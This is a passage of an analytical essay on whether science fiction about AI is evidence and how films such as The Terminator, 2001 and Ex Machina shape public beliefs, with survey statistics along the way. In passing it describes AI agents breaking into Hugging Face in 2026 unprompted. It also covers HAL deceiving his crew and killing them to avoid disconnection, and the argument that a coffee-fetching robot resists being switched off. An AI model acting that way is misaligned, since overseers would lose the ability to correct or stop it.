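Bostrom also made clear that his premise was only a supposition, and he called the research on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. The Budapest students easily pictured robot wars but rarely expected one, which counts somewhat against his premise, though good-story bias may still have affected which futures occurred to them.

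### The defence from science

Scientists also reason about events that never happened. Aristotle taught that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo asked readers to imagine tying a light stone to a heavy one. If Aristotle was right, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so Galileo found a contradiction in Aristotle's claim without doing an experiment.

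The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that thought experiments are occasionally a "potent tool for increasing man's understanding of nature". The *Introduction* (2014) to an issue of the journal *Perspectives on Science* quotes him with approval, but also raises the question of whether Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones refuted Aristotle.

Many people would agree that a machine that never let anyone come to harm would be good to have. In "With Folded Hands", Williamson imagines humanoid machines that follow this rule perfectly, and the main character, Underhill, ends up with nothing he is allowed to do. Readers who are horrified by this learn that they want something besides safety, whether or not they believe such machines could exist.

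The story's lack of realism even helps. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that scientific models should leave things out, because too much information hides the pattern that matters. She is writing about models rather than novels, but Williamson does something similar. His humanoids face no lawsuits, power cuts or serious competitors, which would make it harder for the reader to see what is wrong with perfect safety.

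But Galileo's argument fits into a paragraph, where a reader can check every step. A novelist has hundreds of pages in which to make the hero charming and the villain forgetful, and a reader may accept a weak step because the scene is exciting. The best safeguard, which Yudkowsky suggests, is to argue the issue in its own right. Someone who can explain what is wrong with a rule of perfect safety without mentioning Underhill no longer needs the story.

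Yudkowsky's own essay is a good example, because he uses a fictional hero with a 30 percent sword to teach something true about fiction.

### Making the familiar strange

The critic Darko Suvin wouldn't have asked science fiction for forecasts. Suvin (2014), in *Estrangement and Cognition*, a chapter from his 1979 book reprinted with a new postscript, defines the genre as the literature of "cognitive estrangement". Estrangement means showing something so that people recognize it but find it unfamiliar. Suvin took the idea partly from the playwright Bertolt Brecht. Brecht admired how Galileo looked at a swinging chandelier as if he had never expected it to swing, which led him to work out the rules of its motion.

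The word "cognitive" in Suvin's definition of science fiction excludes fairy tales. A storyteller who writes about a flying carpet doesn't pretend that a carpet could fly in a world with gravity. A science-fiction writer introduces something new, which Suvin calls a novum, and works out its consequences rigorously. According to *The “Suvin Event”* (Canavan, 2016), the reader moves back and forth, using familiar assumptions to understand the novum and then looking at the familiar world again with the novum in mind.

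Forster's "The Machine Stops" can still help readers notice something about how they already live. Someone who reads about Vashti talking to her son through a glowing plate may see her own day of video calls differently. Forster couldn't have known about video calls, and readers don't learn from his story how likely any future is.

Suvin's view answers Yudkowsky by giving up most of what Yudkowsky was attacking. Suvin says that science fiction has no duty to predict technology. He wants it to offer a "mapping of possible alternatives", which doesn't show which alternative will come about. His own postscript supports this point. He writes that in the 1960s he had assumed history was flowing towards socialism, despite some setbacks.

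Suvin's defence also covers fewer works than it seems to, and most voters don't get their picture of AI from the works it does cover. Canavan reports that Suvin considered 90 to 95 percent of science fiction perishable, written for quick profit, and found artistic significance only in the rest, by authors such as Lem and Ursula Le Guin.

The word "cognitive" raises a further difficulty. The critic Carl Freedman proposed replacing "cognition" with "cognition effect", because what matters is the rational attitude a work takes towards its inventions, whether or not an outside judge would find them rational. Canavan thinks Suvin meant this all along. The distinction is a sensible way to sort books, but a story that treats a false premise rationally should worry Yudkowsky, since it is more likely to mislead someone than a story about a flying carpet.

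### Robots that stand for people

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, also objects to reading these stories as forecasts, because she thinks most of them aren't really about machines. In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, she argues that the robots are "about us". On her reading, *The Terminator* expresses a wish for a saviour, and the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which anyone might secretly be a machine, is about telling friends from enemies. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world.

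In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), people run the totalitarian world government. Hermann (2024) points out in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* that an AI system called Indra runs it in the 2020 television version. The writers needed a power that answered to nobody, and by 2020 an AI was an obvious choice. Hermann suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would also have an AI run the court that prosecutes Josef K. without telling him why.

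If Hermann is right, asking whether Skynet is realistic is like asking whether the animals in *Animal Farm* could really run a farm. A machine that stands for tyranny has to be all-powerful, so its power in the story isn't evidence about real computers. Hermann and Yudkowsky agree that the films are a poor guide to AI, but Yudkowsky wants people to think about the power of minds more intelligent than their own. In 2018, Hermann was more concerned with harms that were already happening, such as police software that learns from biased records and directs officers to the same minorities as before.

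In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world, and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fictional origins. Even if that history is correct, it doesn't refute the idea. People told stories about flying to the Moon long before rockets took anyone there.

Hermann's claim is convincing for the films she discusses, but she chose those films herself, and nobody seems to have counted how many stories about AI are mainly metaphors. Some are clearly both metaphors and stories about actual AI. A player can enjoy *Universal Paperclips* as a satire on companies that must always grow, but Lantz based it on a thought experiment about an actual superintelligence. A metaphor also depends on some resemblance between the things it compares. In *Brave New World*, an AI could stand for unaccountable government because people already found automated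 decisions hard to question, which is a fact about machines as well as people.

Her 2018 article also describes AI as a technical tool and warns against imagining it as an uncontrollable force. That description was fair for the translation and recruitment software of the time. It fits less well in 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Although this was not a machine takeover like Skynet's, the worry about losing control of software can no longer be treated only as a metaphor for something else.

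### Listening to stories on purpose

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Claire Craig, a geophysicist who once directed the UK's Government Office for Science, have made the most detailed proposal for using stories as evidence. They set it out in their 2021 book *Storylistening* and summarized it in a commentary, Dillon and Craig (2022). They ask what a group of people can learn by paying careful attention to existing stories, not how to tell a persuasive one. Their proposal doesn't rely on the popular belief that fiction makes readers kinder, for which they find surprisingly little evidence. They give stories four functions.

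Stories can offer new points of view, including nonhuman ones, and these affect how people frame a problem. Le Guin's story "Vaster than Empires and More Slow", for example, includes alien perspectives and shows some of the limits of empathy. Stories can also help people understand collective identities, such as that of AI researchers. Dillon's research suggests that the stories these researchers share have influenced what they study and even their choice of career.

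Stories can also serve as models. Jane Austen's novels give a modern reader some sense of the rules of middle-class life in early nineteenth-century England, though they leave out war and colonialism almost entirely. Dillon and Craig call this surrogative reasoning, or reasoning about a stand-in when the real system is out of reach. Finally, stories can help people anticipate future events. In 2009 two British scholars, Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy, told the Queen that nobody had foreseen the financial crash because of "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". Dillon and Craig suggest that attention to earlier fiction about finance might have helped.

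It might have, but the right novels are easy to pick out after a crash. Beforehand, a treasury official would have had to find them among all the novels about disasters that never happened. The good-story illustration has the same problem, since a library contains the true future along with many exciting false ones.

Dillon and Craig acknowledge that stories mislead. They write that people "get drunk on charismatic stories", which draw attention away from everything around them. Their example is the humanoid robot, since real AI is more often spread across many computers. They also say that a story doesn't provide scientific knowledge. Before anyone relies on one, they want an expert to assess its "metonymic legitimacy", or whether its particular events can fairly represent the general case. Austen's drawing rooms, for example, can represent the marriage market but not the British economy.

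Another of their 2022 articles, *Storylistening*, is about climate change and defines narrative evidence as the product of expert, critical engagement with stories. This avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection, because the evidence is an analysis that others can challenge, not the plot itself. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) takes a similar approach. It analyses almost 100 recent works of science fiction and also draws on interviews with technologists, writers and other experts, so it doesn't rely on the stories alone.

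Yudkowsky and the storylisteners both think a famous film can determine which questions people ask. He would rather leave films out of the discussion, because he thinks people stop thinking for themselves when they recall someone else's invention. The storylisteners would add less familiar stories so that no single one dominates. Yudkowsky's advice is hard to follow in public, because someone else will mention *The Terminator*. The storylisteners' approach depends on choosing the extra stories carefully, since a random selection would mostly repeat the same bias. Neither side has shown by experiment that its remedy leads to better judgements about AI.

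### Which claims can a story support?

Whether a story counts as evidence depends on what it is used to prove. A story can show that an idea is coherent, but not that it is possible. The hypnotic drones in *Universal Paperclips* work because Lantz says so, which is not evidence of whether real ones would work. Stories are more useful against claims that something can't happen. If an official insists that a machine built to protect people couldn't harm them, "With Folded Hands" is a coherent counterexample, and the official has to explain what would prevent that outcome.

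Stories can also explain how a mechanism might work, if readers can check it outside the story. Calvin's account of how a Machine allows for a disobedient steel director relies on division that anyone can do, and it would be just as valid for a human planner. In Chen Qiufan's "The Golden Elephant", an insurance system picks up a caste prejudice that nobody taught it. The story doesn't prove that this could happen, but the police software that Hermann describes also learned an old injustice from its data. That real case is evidence for the mechanism, which another story would not be. Chen's readers would at least know to ask an insurer what its system had learned.

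Stories are most useful for teaching readers about their own values. A reader who feels real dismay at the fate of Underhill, a fictional character, learns something about what she wants from a machine that she couldn't have learned from a table of forecasts. She should still be careful, because an author can produce dismay with a sad enough scene, and people predict their own feelings badly. She is also judging from outside. Sledge wakes from his operation happy, and if anyone asked the people in Williamson's story whether they regretted the humanoids, some would honestly say no. The story can't settle whether their contentment or her dismay should count for more, but it makes the disagreement hard to avoid.

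A story gives almost no evidence of how likely an outcome is. Yudkowsky allows that an author's choices deserve some weight, since Vinge may have weakened his traveller because of what he expected to happen. But Vinge may also have done it to keep the plot going, and his 1993 essay gives his forecast, with dates.

A story can indirectly change a forecaster's estimate by drawing attention to a possibility she had overlooked. Suppose she has never considered that machines might quietly move their opponents out of important jobs, as they do in "The Evitable Conflict". If she thinks it over and finds it feasible, she should slightly raise her estimate of the overall chance that people will lose control. If she then reads nine more stories with the same idea, she has no reason to raise it again.

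## What do audiences take from films and novels about AI?

Few people examine a film as carefully as Dillon and Craig recommend. Viewers usually forget most of it, and a pollster may ask them about AI years later. Researchers have two main explanations of how the film could affect their answers, and a few studies have tested whether fiction about robots and AI has this effect.

### How a story could change a belief

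Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, to the point where a reader stops noticing the room. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments in which students read "Murder at the Mall", a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. Green and Brock measured how absorbed each reader had been and asked about the real world, for instance how common such attacks are and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. The more absorbed readers gave answers more in line with the story. They also marked fewer passages when asked to point out anything in it that rang false. It made little difference whether the students thought they were reading fiction or journalism.

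Green and Brock explain the effect by saying that people busy picturing events and worrying about the characters don't stop to argue. But a researcher can't simply decide how absorbed each reader will be. Someone who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping for that reason.

The other explanation, cultivation, attributes the effect to thousands of hours of viewing rather than one gripping story. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to picture the world as television shows it. They compared Americans who watched at least four hours a day with those who watched two hours or less. Their questions offered one answer close to official statistics and another closer to television. Television was full of police officers, and heavy viewers were more likely to overestimate how many men worked in law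 enforcement. They also more often overestimated their own chance of encountering violence in a given week.

Heavy viewers also differ from light viewers in age, income and education. When the sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalysed similar data in 1980 and allowed for several such differences at once, most of the relationship disappeared. Later researchers kept finding a small one. A 2021 review of five decades of cultivation research put the average correlation at about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's answers that viewing could account for:

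0.11² ≈ 0.012

That is about 1 percent.

Cultivation also needs a fairly consistent message, which fiction about AI doesn't provide. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans which images of AI came to mind. Respondents could choose several, and 647 chose helpful robots while 527 chose killer robots. Someone who has spent years watching both R2-D2 and the Terminator might come to like machines or to fear them.

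### Do the effects fade?

The evidence on whether the effects last is mixed, and it comes from stories about other subjects. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the effects of fiction can grow over time. They had 81 people read either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story. People who read the false claims tended to believe them, and the effect was larger among those tested two weeks later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, and a common explanation is that people remember a claim after forgetting that it came from an unreliable source.

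Rachel Howell found that British audiences left the climate film *The Age of Stupid* (2009) more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act, but these changes hadn't lasted when she surveyed them again 10 to 14 weeks later.

The two results may be compatible, because Appel and Richter tested factual beliefs and Howell tested concern and motivation. A viewer of *Terminator 2* might get over her fright within days and still assume, twenty years later, that the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware. This is only a guess. Pintér's Hungarian review of English-language research on fiction about AI and robots, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), lists the lack of long-term studies among the field's gaps.

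### The "killer robots" experiment

In 2013 a coalition of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of such weapons accused the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they summarized for Good Authority, a political-science site.

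Young and Carpenter tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. They also varied the order of the questions. Half of the respondents first said which science-fiction films and series they had seen, so that they would have these in mind when giving their opinion of the weapons, and the rest gave their opinion first. Neither the label nor the order made a significant difference in the sample as a whole.

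People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. Pintér, citing the full 2018 article, adds that viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* opposed the weapons more often than viewers of utopian ones such as *Star Trek*.

Young and Carpenter could not control what people had been watching since childhood, so the link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. They did control the order of their questions, so the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first is better evidence that films matter. But it appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and chance results are more likely in small groups.

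Respondents gave moral and tactical reasons for their opinions, and few mentioned science fiction. In an earlier analysis for the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter had concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear people already had. Pintér describes a related argument by the media researcher Jenny Kitzinger, who thinks scientists use science fiction as an alibi. Blaming films for the public's worries about a technology lets scientists avoid answering those worries. Young and Carpenter's results support her, at least for autonomous weapons.

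### What a sentence and a picture can do

In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). One group also read a sentence about AI's benefits, such as making people safer, and another read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither.

The researchers also varied the pictures, showing participants either no picture, an Amazon Echo with the Siri logo, two friendly-looking personal robots, or a group of film villains (a Terminator, Skynet's logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* series). Participants then said how strongly they supported developing AI, funding it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (complete opposition) to 4 (complete support).

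People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra sentence. The difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.17. This measure is called Cohen's *d*, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

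The film villains had no significant effect by themselves, and their effect in combination with the text was also small. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains and read the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Echo and Siri and read the hopeful one. A picture of a Terminator may therefore slightly strengthen a warning that somebody is already making.

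Pintér concludes from this experiment that science-fiction films could fundamentally influence public acceptance of AI. That goes well beyond what Bingaman and colleagues found, because nobody in the experiment watched a film. Two hours of *The Terminator* might affect people much more than a photograph, since absorption takes time. The film might also affect them less, because a cinema audience knows it is watching fiction, while the experiment's sentences began "Some say" and sounded like claims about the real world.

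### Why the surveys disagree

Most other researchers have asked people how much science fiction they watch and compared the answers with their opinions about AI, with conflicting results. Pintér reports that Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 Americans in 2015 and found a moderate link between watching science fiction and fearing autonomous robots and AI, after allowing for demographic differences. In *The Future of Farming* (2025), Bingaman and Tellesen found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more supportive of AI in agriculture.

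In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were also more in favour of developing technologies to upload a human mind to a computer and to make other planets habitable, neither of which exists yet. For making planets habitable, viewers' self-reported immersion mediated the link, as transportation theory predicts. However, the researchers recorded people who rarely watched science fiction as having no immersion, so their measure of immersion partly reflected how much people watched.

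Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, offer a partial explanation for the conflict. They questioned the same Americans more than once between March and October 2020 and looked at how each person's support for AI changed. How much science fiction people watched didn't predict the change by itself, but it did in combination with other habits. According to Pintér, fans who followed technology news were more supportive of AI, while fans who often discussed technology with other people were less supportive.

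A sample of news coverage from those months presented AI as progress more often than as a danger, by 55 percent to 33 percent. Brewer and colleagues had therefore expected the news to make the friendly machines in fiction seem more relevant and the menacing ones less so. This makes sense, because someone who has seen both WALL-E and Skynet needs some way to decide which is more like real AI. But testing several combinations of habits raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck, so this result should be tested again.

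The studies also cover very different topics. Someone can consistently oppose a weapon that kills without human approval and welcome a machine that weeds lettuce.

| Study | People | Opinion measured | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter | 1,000 Americans | Autonomous weapons | Heavy viewers were more opposed |
| Liang and Lee | 1,541 Americans | Fear of robots and AI | Viewers were more fearful |
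| Brewer and colleagues | A US national panel | Change in support for AI | Depended on news and conversation |
| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 Americans | Whether AI could take over the world | No link with getting information from entertainment |
| Bingaman and Tellesen | Californians | AI in farming | Heavy viewers were more supportive |

Nader and colleagues also looked at whether people considered entertainment realistic about AI. They had first run focus groups in which students and staff at the University of Texas watched clips from films such as *Terminator 2* and *Her*, and they used the discussions to write the survey questions. In the survey, those who found entertainment realistic were "nearly 4 times more likely" to say they could have an emotional relationship with an AI. This figure compares odds, which exaggerate the difference here. Among people who thought entertainment realistic,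 153 said they could have such a relationship and 208 said they couldn't. Among those who thought it unrealistic, the figures were 23 and 126. The ratio of the odds is

(153 / 208) / (23 / 126) ≈ 4.0

but the shares are 153/361, or 42 percent, and 23/149, or 15 percent. The first share is less than three times the second, which is still a large gap.

The gap was much smaller for the belief that AI can take over the world. Of the people who considered entertainment realistic, 24 percent held this belief, compared with 19 percent of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), which means that a gap at least this large would appear by chance in only about one in 200 surveys if the two beliefs were unrelated. But the counts they print give a *p*-value of about 0.19, or roughly one in five surveys. Their test may have included people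 who gave neutral answers. The survey is weak evidence that people who consider entertainment realistic are more likely to believe AI can take over.

### Would they have thought so anyway?

Even a large and reliable link between watching science fiction and having an opinion about AI wouldn't show that the films caused the opinion, because people's opinions could affect which films they watch and how they judge them. A person who already fears a takeover is likely to find *The Terminator* realistic, and one who is fascinated by robots will seek out films about them.

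Viewing and opinion could also have a common cause, such as an interest in technology. Take a hypothetical group of 100 people who are keen on technology and 100 who aren't. Of the keen ones, 80 watch a lot of science fiction and 70 percent support AI. Of the others, 20 watch a lot and 30 percent support AI. If the films have no effect, so that heavy and light viewers within each group are equally supportive, 62 percent of all heavy viewers would still support AI, compared with 38 percent of light viewers.

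| | Keen on technology | Not keen | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers | 56 of 80 support AI | 6 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
| Light viewers | 14 of 20 support AI | 24 of 80 | 38 of 100 |

A pollster who didn't ask about interest in technology would find 62 percent support among heavy viewers and 38 percent among light viewers, and might conclude that science fiction persuades people. Researchers can correct only for the common causes they think to measure, such as age and education. Questioning the same people repeatedly, as Brewer and colleagues did, accounts for initial differences between them, but something other than science fiction may still make the opinions of people keen on technology change faster.

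Mateo Sanguino (2025), in *The Pygmalion effect in AI*, makes a stronger claim, that films significantly influence public perception of AI. His methods include a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series, such as the number of films about AI each year, improve forecasts of another, such as the number of research papers. This doesn't show that the first causes the second. Christmas card sales, for example, predict Christmas but don't cause it. Similarly, excitement about a new technology could reach film studios a few years before it shows up in opinion polls, so films could predict public opinion without influencing it.

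### An hour of direct argument

A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how much a deliberate attempt to persuade people changes their views. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligent machines would kill everyone, as he and Yudkowsky do in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

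In their preprint *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

This change is less dramatic than it sounds, because respondents chose one of seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 percent (midpoint 50) to 60–80 percent (midpoint 70). The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with 9 of the 15 raising their answer. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

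The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median answer was 50 percent before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him, and Kestin and Soares had no comparison group who heard a different talk. Soares, the speaker, is also one of the two authors. The survey is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can affect interested newcomers, but it can't show how it would affect the general public.

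It also provides little evidence about films, because Soares told his listeners what to conclude and they answered within minutes. Viewers of the Terminator films have to work out for themselves whether the story has any bearing on real computers.

### Do friendlier stories explain East Asia?

In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype of a robot-loving Japan suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they don't represent their countries. People sometimes credit Astro Boy with that supposed Japanese love of robots and blame the Terminator for American fear of them. The study did not test the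 influence of films, but Mexican cinemas show much the same Hollywood films as American ones, so it is hard to see how films could have put these two groups at opposite ends of the scale.

Recent polls about AI, as opposed to robots, do find friendlier attitudes in parts of East Asia. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, about half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. Mateo Sanguino cites a comparison in which Chinese respondents were more optimistic about AI than German ones.

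Pintér describes a study of newspaper reports on AlphaGo, the program that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chinese newspapers treated the program as less of a threat than American ones did, and the researchers attributed this partly to the lack of an apocalyptic tradition in Chinese fiction about AI.

But countries differ in many other ways that could affect opinion, such as how fast their economies have grown and how much people trust the government to control a new technology. *Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) compares 20 economies and looks for explanations such as people's awareness, knowledge and trust in institutions. The newspapers' coverage could also have reflected government policy, or the fact that the beaten champion wasn't Chinese.

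Comparing people within one country would be a fairer test. If friendly stories make people less worried about AI, South Koreans who grew up mainly on Hollywood's killer robots should be more worried than South Koreans of the same age and education who grew up on gentler ones. Until someone makes a comparison like this, the claim about East Asia rests on a few well-known characters and a difference in attitudes that could have several other causes.

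### What the studies don't measure

The most important gap in this research is that it doesn't show how films affect people's beliefs about superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly exceed human abilities. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, Liang and Lee about robots and AI in general, and Brewer and colleagues about support for AI, which many respondents in 2020 would have taken to mean Siri or a self-driving car. *Ex Machina* could leave a viewer with the same opinion of AI research but a quite different idea of whether a superior mind would be easy to confine, and a question about research funding wouldn't detect that change.

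The closest attempt in Pintér's review is a 2024 study by Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini. They questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science-fiction films and read an article about people interacting with robots. About half of the students expected social anxiety to grow as people come to live with superintelligent machines, and nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But the study doesn't show what the students thought beforehand, as Pintér points out, so they may already have held these views.

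Most of the larger surveys also predate ChatGPT, which gave the later Budapest students something besides films to draw on. Figures from 2013 or 2020 are therefore a poor guide to audiences in 2026. Nearly all of these researchers asked about films and television, so there is even less evidence about novels and art.

An experiment could fill much of the gap. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch a film about superintelligence or an unrelated thriller, then question them straight afterwards and again some months later. They would need a lot of people. For an experiment with two equal groups, a standard rule for the number required in each is

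*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. If a film had the same effect as the sentences that Bingaman and colleagues used, *d* would be 0.17 and *n* would be 16/0.0289, or about 550. The researchers would need about 1,100 people to watch a whole film. With 128 people, they could reliably detect only an effect about three times as large.

Asking only whether people support AI would miss much of what a film might do. Researchers could follow the Budapest interviewers and ask separately what viewers can picture and what they expect, because a film might change one without changing the other.

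## Which false expectations do the familiar stories create?

A viewer who trusted the best-known films would expect a dangerous machine to look human, hate people and be the work of a single genius. She would expect the danger to begin when the machine became conscious, and to lead to an open war that people win. Nobody has measured how much *The Terminator* shapes viewers' beliefs about superintelligence, but it is easier to check whether these expectations are true.

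For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI. The academics mentioned *The Terminator* most often, then HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, and then a group of films that included *Ex Machina*. In that film, Caleb, a young programmer, spends a week at the remote house of a search-engine company's rich founder, testing Ava, a robot the founder has built there. The three stories have less in common than one might expect.

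| Expectation | *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | *2001* | *Ex Machina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It looks human | The assassin does, but Skynet doesn't | No | Partly |
| It hates people | It treats them all as a threat | No clear sign | Ava hates her maker |
| Consciousness comes first | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| The conflict is open war | Yes | No | No |
| People win | Yes, after a nuclear war | Yes, but only one of the crew survives | No |
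| One genius built it | Largely | No | Yes |

### Why machines on screen have bodies

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* concludes that stories about AI in the English-speaking West usually give it a body, tend towards extremes of hope or fear, and come from a narrow range of authors. It reports on four workshops in 2017 and 2018, to which the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, invited more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, politicians and others.

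The workshops produced three explanations for why fictional machines have humanlike bodies. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they start from themselves when they imagine another intelligent being, as they did with gods and angels. Fictional machines also tend to do human jobs, so they are given human shapes, like C-3PO, the translator and diplomat in *Star Wars*. Finally, film and television need something to show, and audiences sympathize easily with the robots in *Westworld* because human actors play them.

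Films probably give AIs bodies mainly because they need actors, since novelists, who don't have to cast anyone, have often written AIs without bodies. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the AI lives in a mainframe computer and can present itself as a man or a woman. Films can also do without bodies, as in *2001*, where HAL is little more than a calm voice and a red light.

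Most directors haven't followed that example. According to *Position* (2024), a paper that criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, Saffari and colleagues examined the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots they studied, 74 (69 percent) had a human shape. The share for all fictional AI may be lower, since they counted only robots.

People who expect a dangerous machine to have a body will look for danger in the wrong place. A program can do harm through bank accounts and other people's computers, and it can run as thousands of copies at once. But the machine in *The Terminator* looks human for a sensible reason. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that people easily spotted earlier models by their rubber skin, so Skynet built one that could get into human shelters. Seeming human does help a machine gain people's trust, though today it would more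 likely imitate their writing or voices than their bodies.

Stories mislead people more by leaving out everything between paradise and ruin than by showing those extremes, which are harder to call false. Control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI, according to an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles described at the workshops. If machines became much more capable than people, it really would matter enormously who controlled them, and the results might be extreme.

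The write-up reports what people said in workshops, and some of it is now out of date. It describes much of what AI stories deal with as "decades if not centuries away", but fluent conversation with a computer, which HAL managed and real computers in 2018 mostly didn't, was commonplace five years later. The participants also recognized that frightening stories can be useful. Some thought fear of nuclear power had helped make its engineers careful about safety.

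### Hatred and conflicting orders

In *The Terminator*, Reese says that Skynet "decided our fate in a microsecond", and the only reason he gives is that it saw everyone as a threat. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. She told Scientific American, for its article *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", but that actual systems have no malevolence.

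HAL comes closer to what worries researchers. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, which he wrote alongside the film, HAL's purpose is to handle information accurately, but the officials behind the mission have also ordered him to hide its true aim from the two astronauts who are awake. Unable to do both, he begins to make mistakes. When the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, he concludes that he must protect himself and finish the mission alone, and he kills crew members because they are in the way.

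HAL put the mission above the crew's lives, and nobody had made sure that he wouldn't. One of the scientists interviewed by Chubb and colleagues called this "an error of specification". The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related point about a robot told to fetch coffee. It doesn't care about its own life, but it has a reason to resist being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. *Terminator 2* hints at this too, since Skynet attacks after its operators try to shut it down.

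The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also resembled HAL more than Skynet, because they were carrying out a task.

HAL is still an imperfect guide. He is proud of his record and says he is afraid as he is being shut down. The film only hints at the conflict in his orders, so a viewer who hasn't read the novel may decide that he simply went mad. *Ex Machina* is better on this point. Ava has good reason to hate her maker, Nathan, who keeps her locked up and plans to erase her memories, and she asks him whether it is strange to have created something that hates him. But she also leaves Caleb, who helped her escape, trapped in the house once he is no longer useful, though she shows no sign of hating him.

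People who expect a machine to be malicious may even cause it to act that way. Scientific American describes MIT Media Lab research in which people who expected a manipulative chatbot started the hostility themselves, and the chatbot then behaved as they had expected.

### Waiting for the machine to wake up

*Position* describes a plot that Saffari and colleagues often found in highly rated films. People treat the machines as inferior, even though the machines are self-aware and want to survive, which causes conflict. A viewer could easily conclude that a machine is safe until it becomes self-aware.

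*2001* avoids this mistake. A television interviewer asks the astronaut Dave Bowman whether HAL has real emotions. Bowman replies that HAL acts as if he does, but doubts that anyone can truthfully say. The audience never finds out, and the answer wouldn't change the fact that HAL kills several of the crew.

People also make this mistake outside the cinema. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check its chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful speech. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) recounts how he became convinced that it was sentient and compared it to a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. Google rejected his claim and later fired him. The public debate was about whether the program had come to life rather than the hateful speech he had been looking for.

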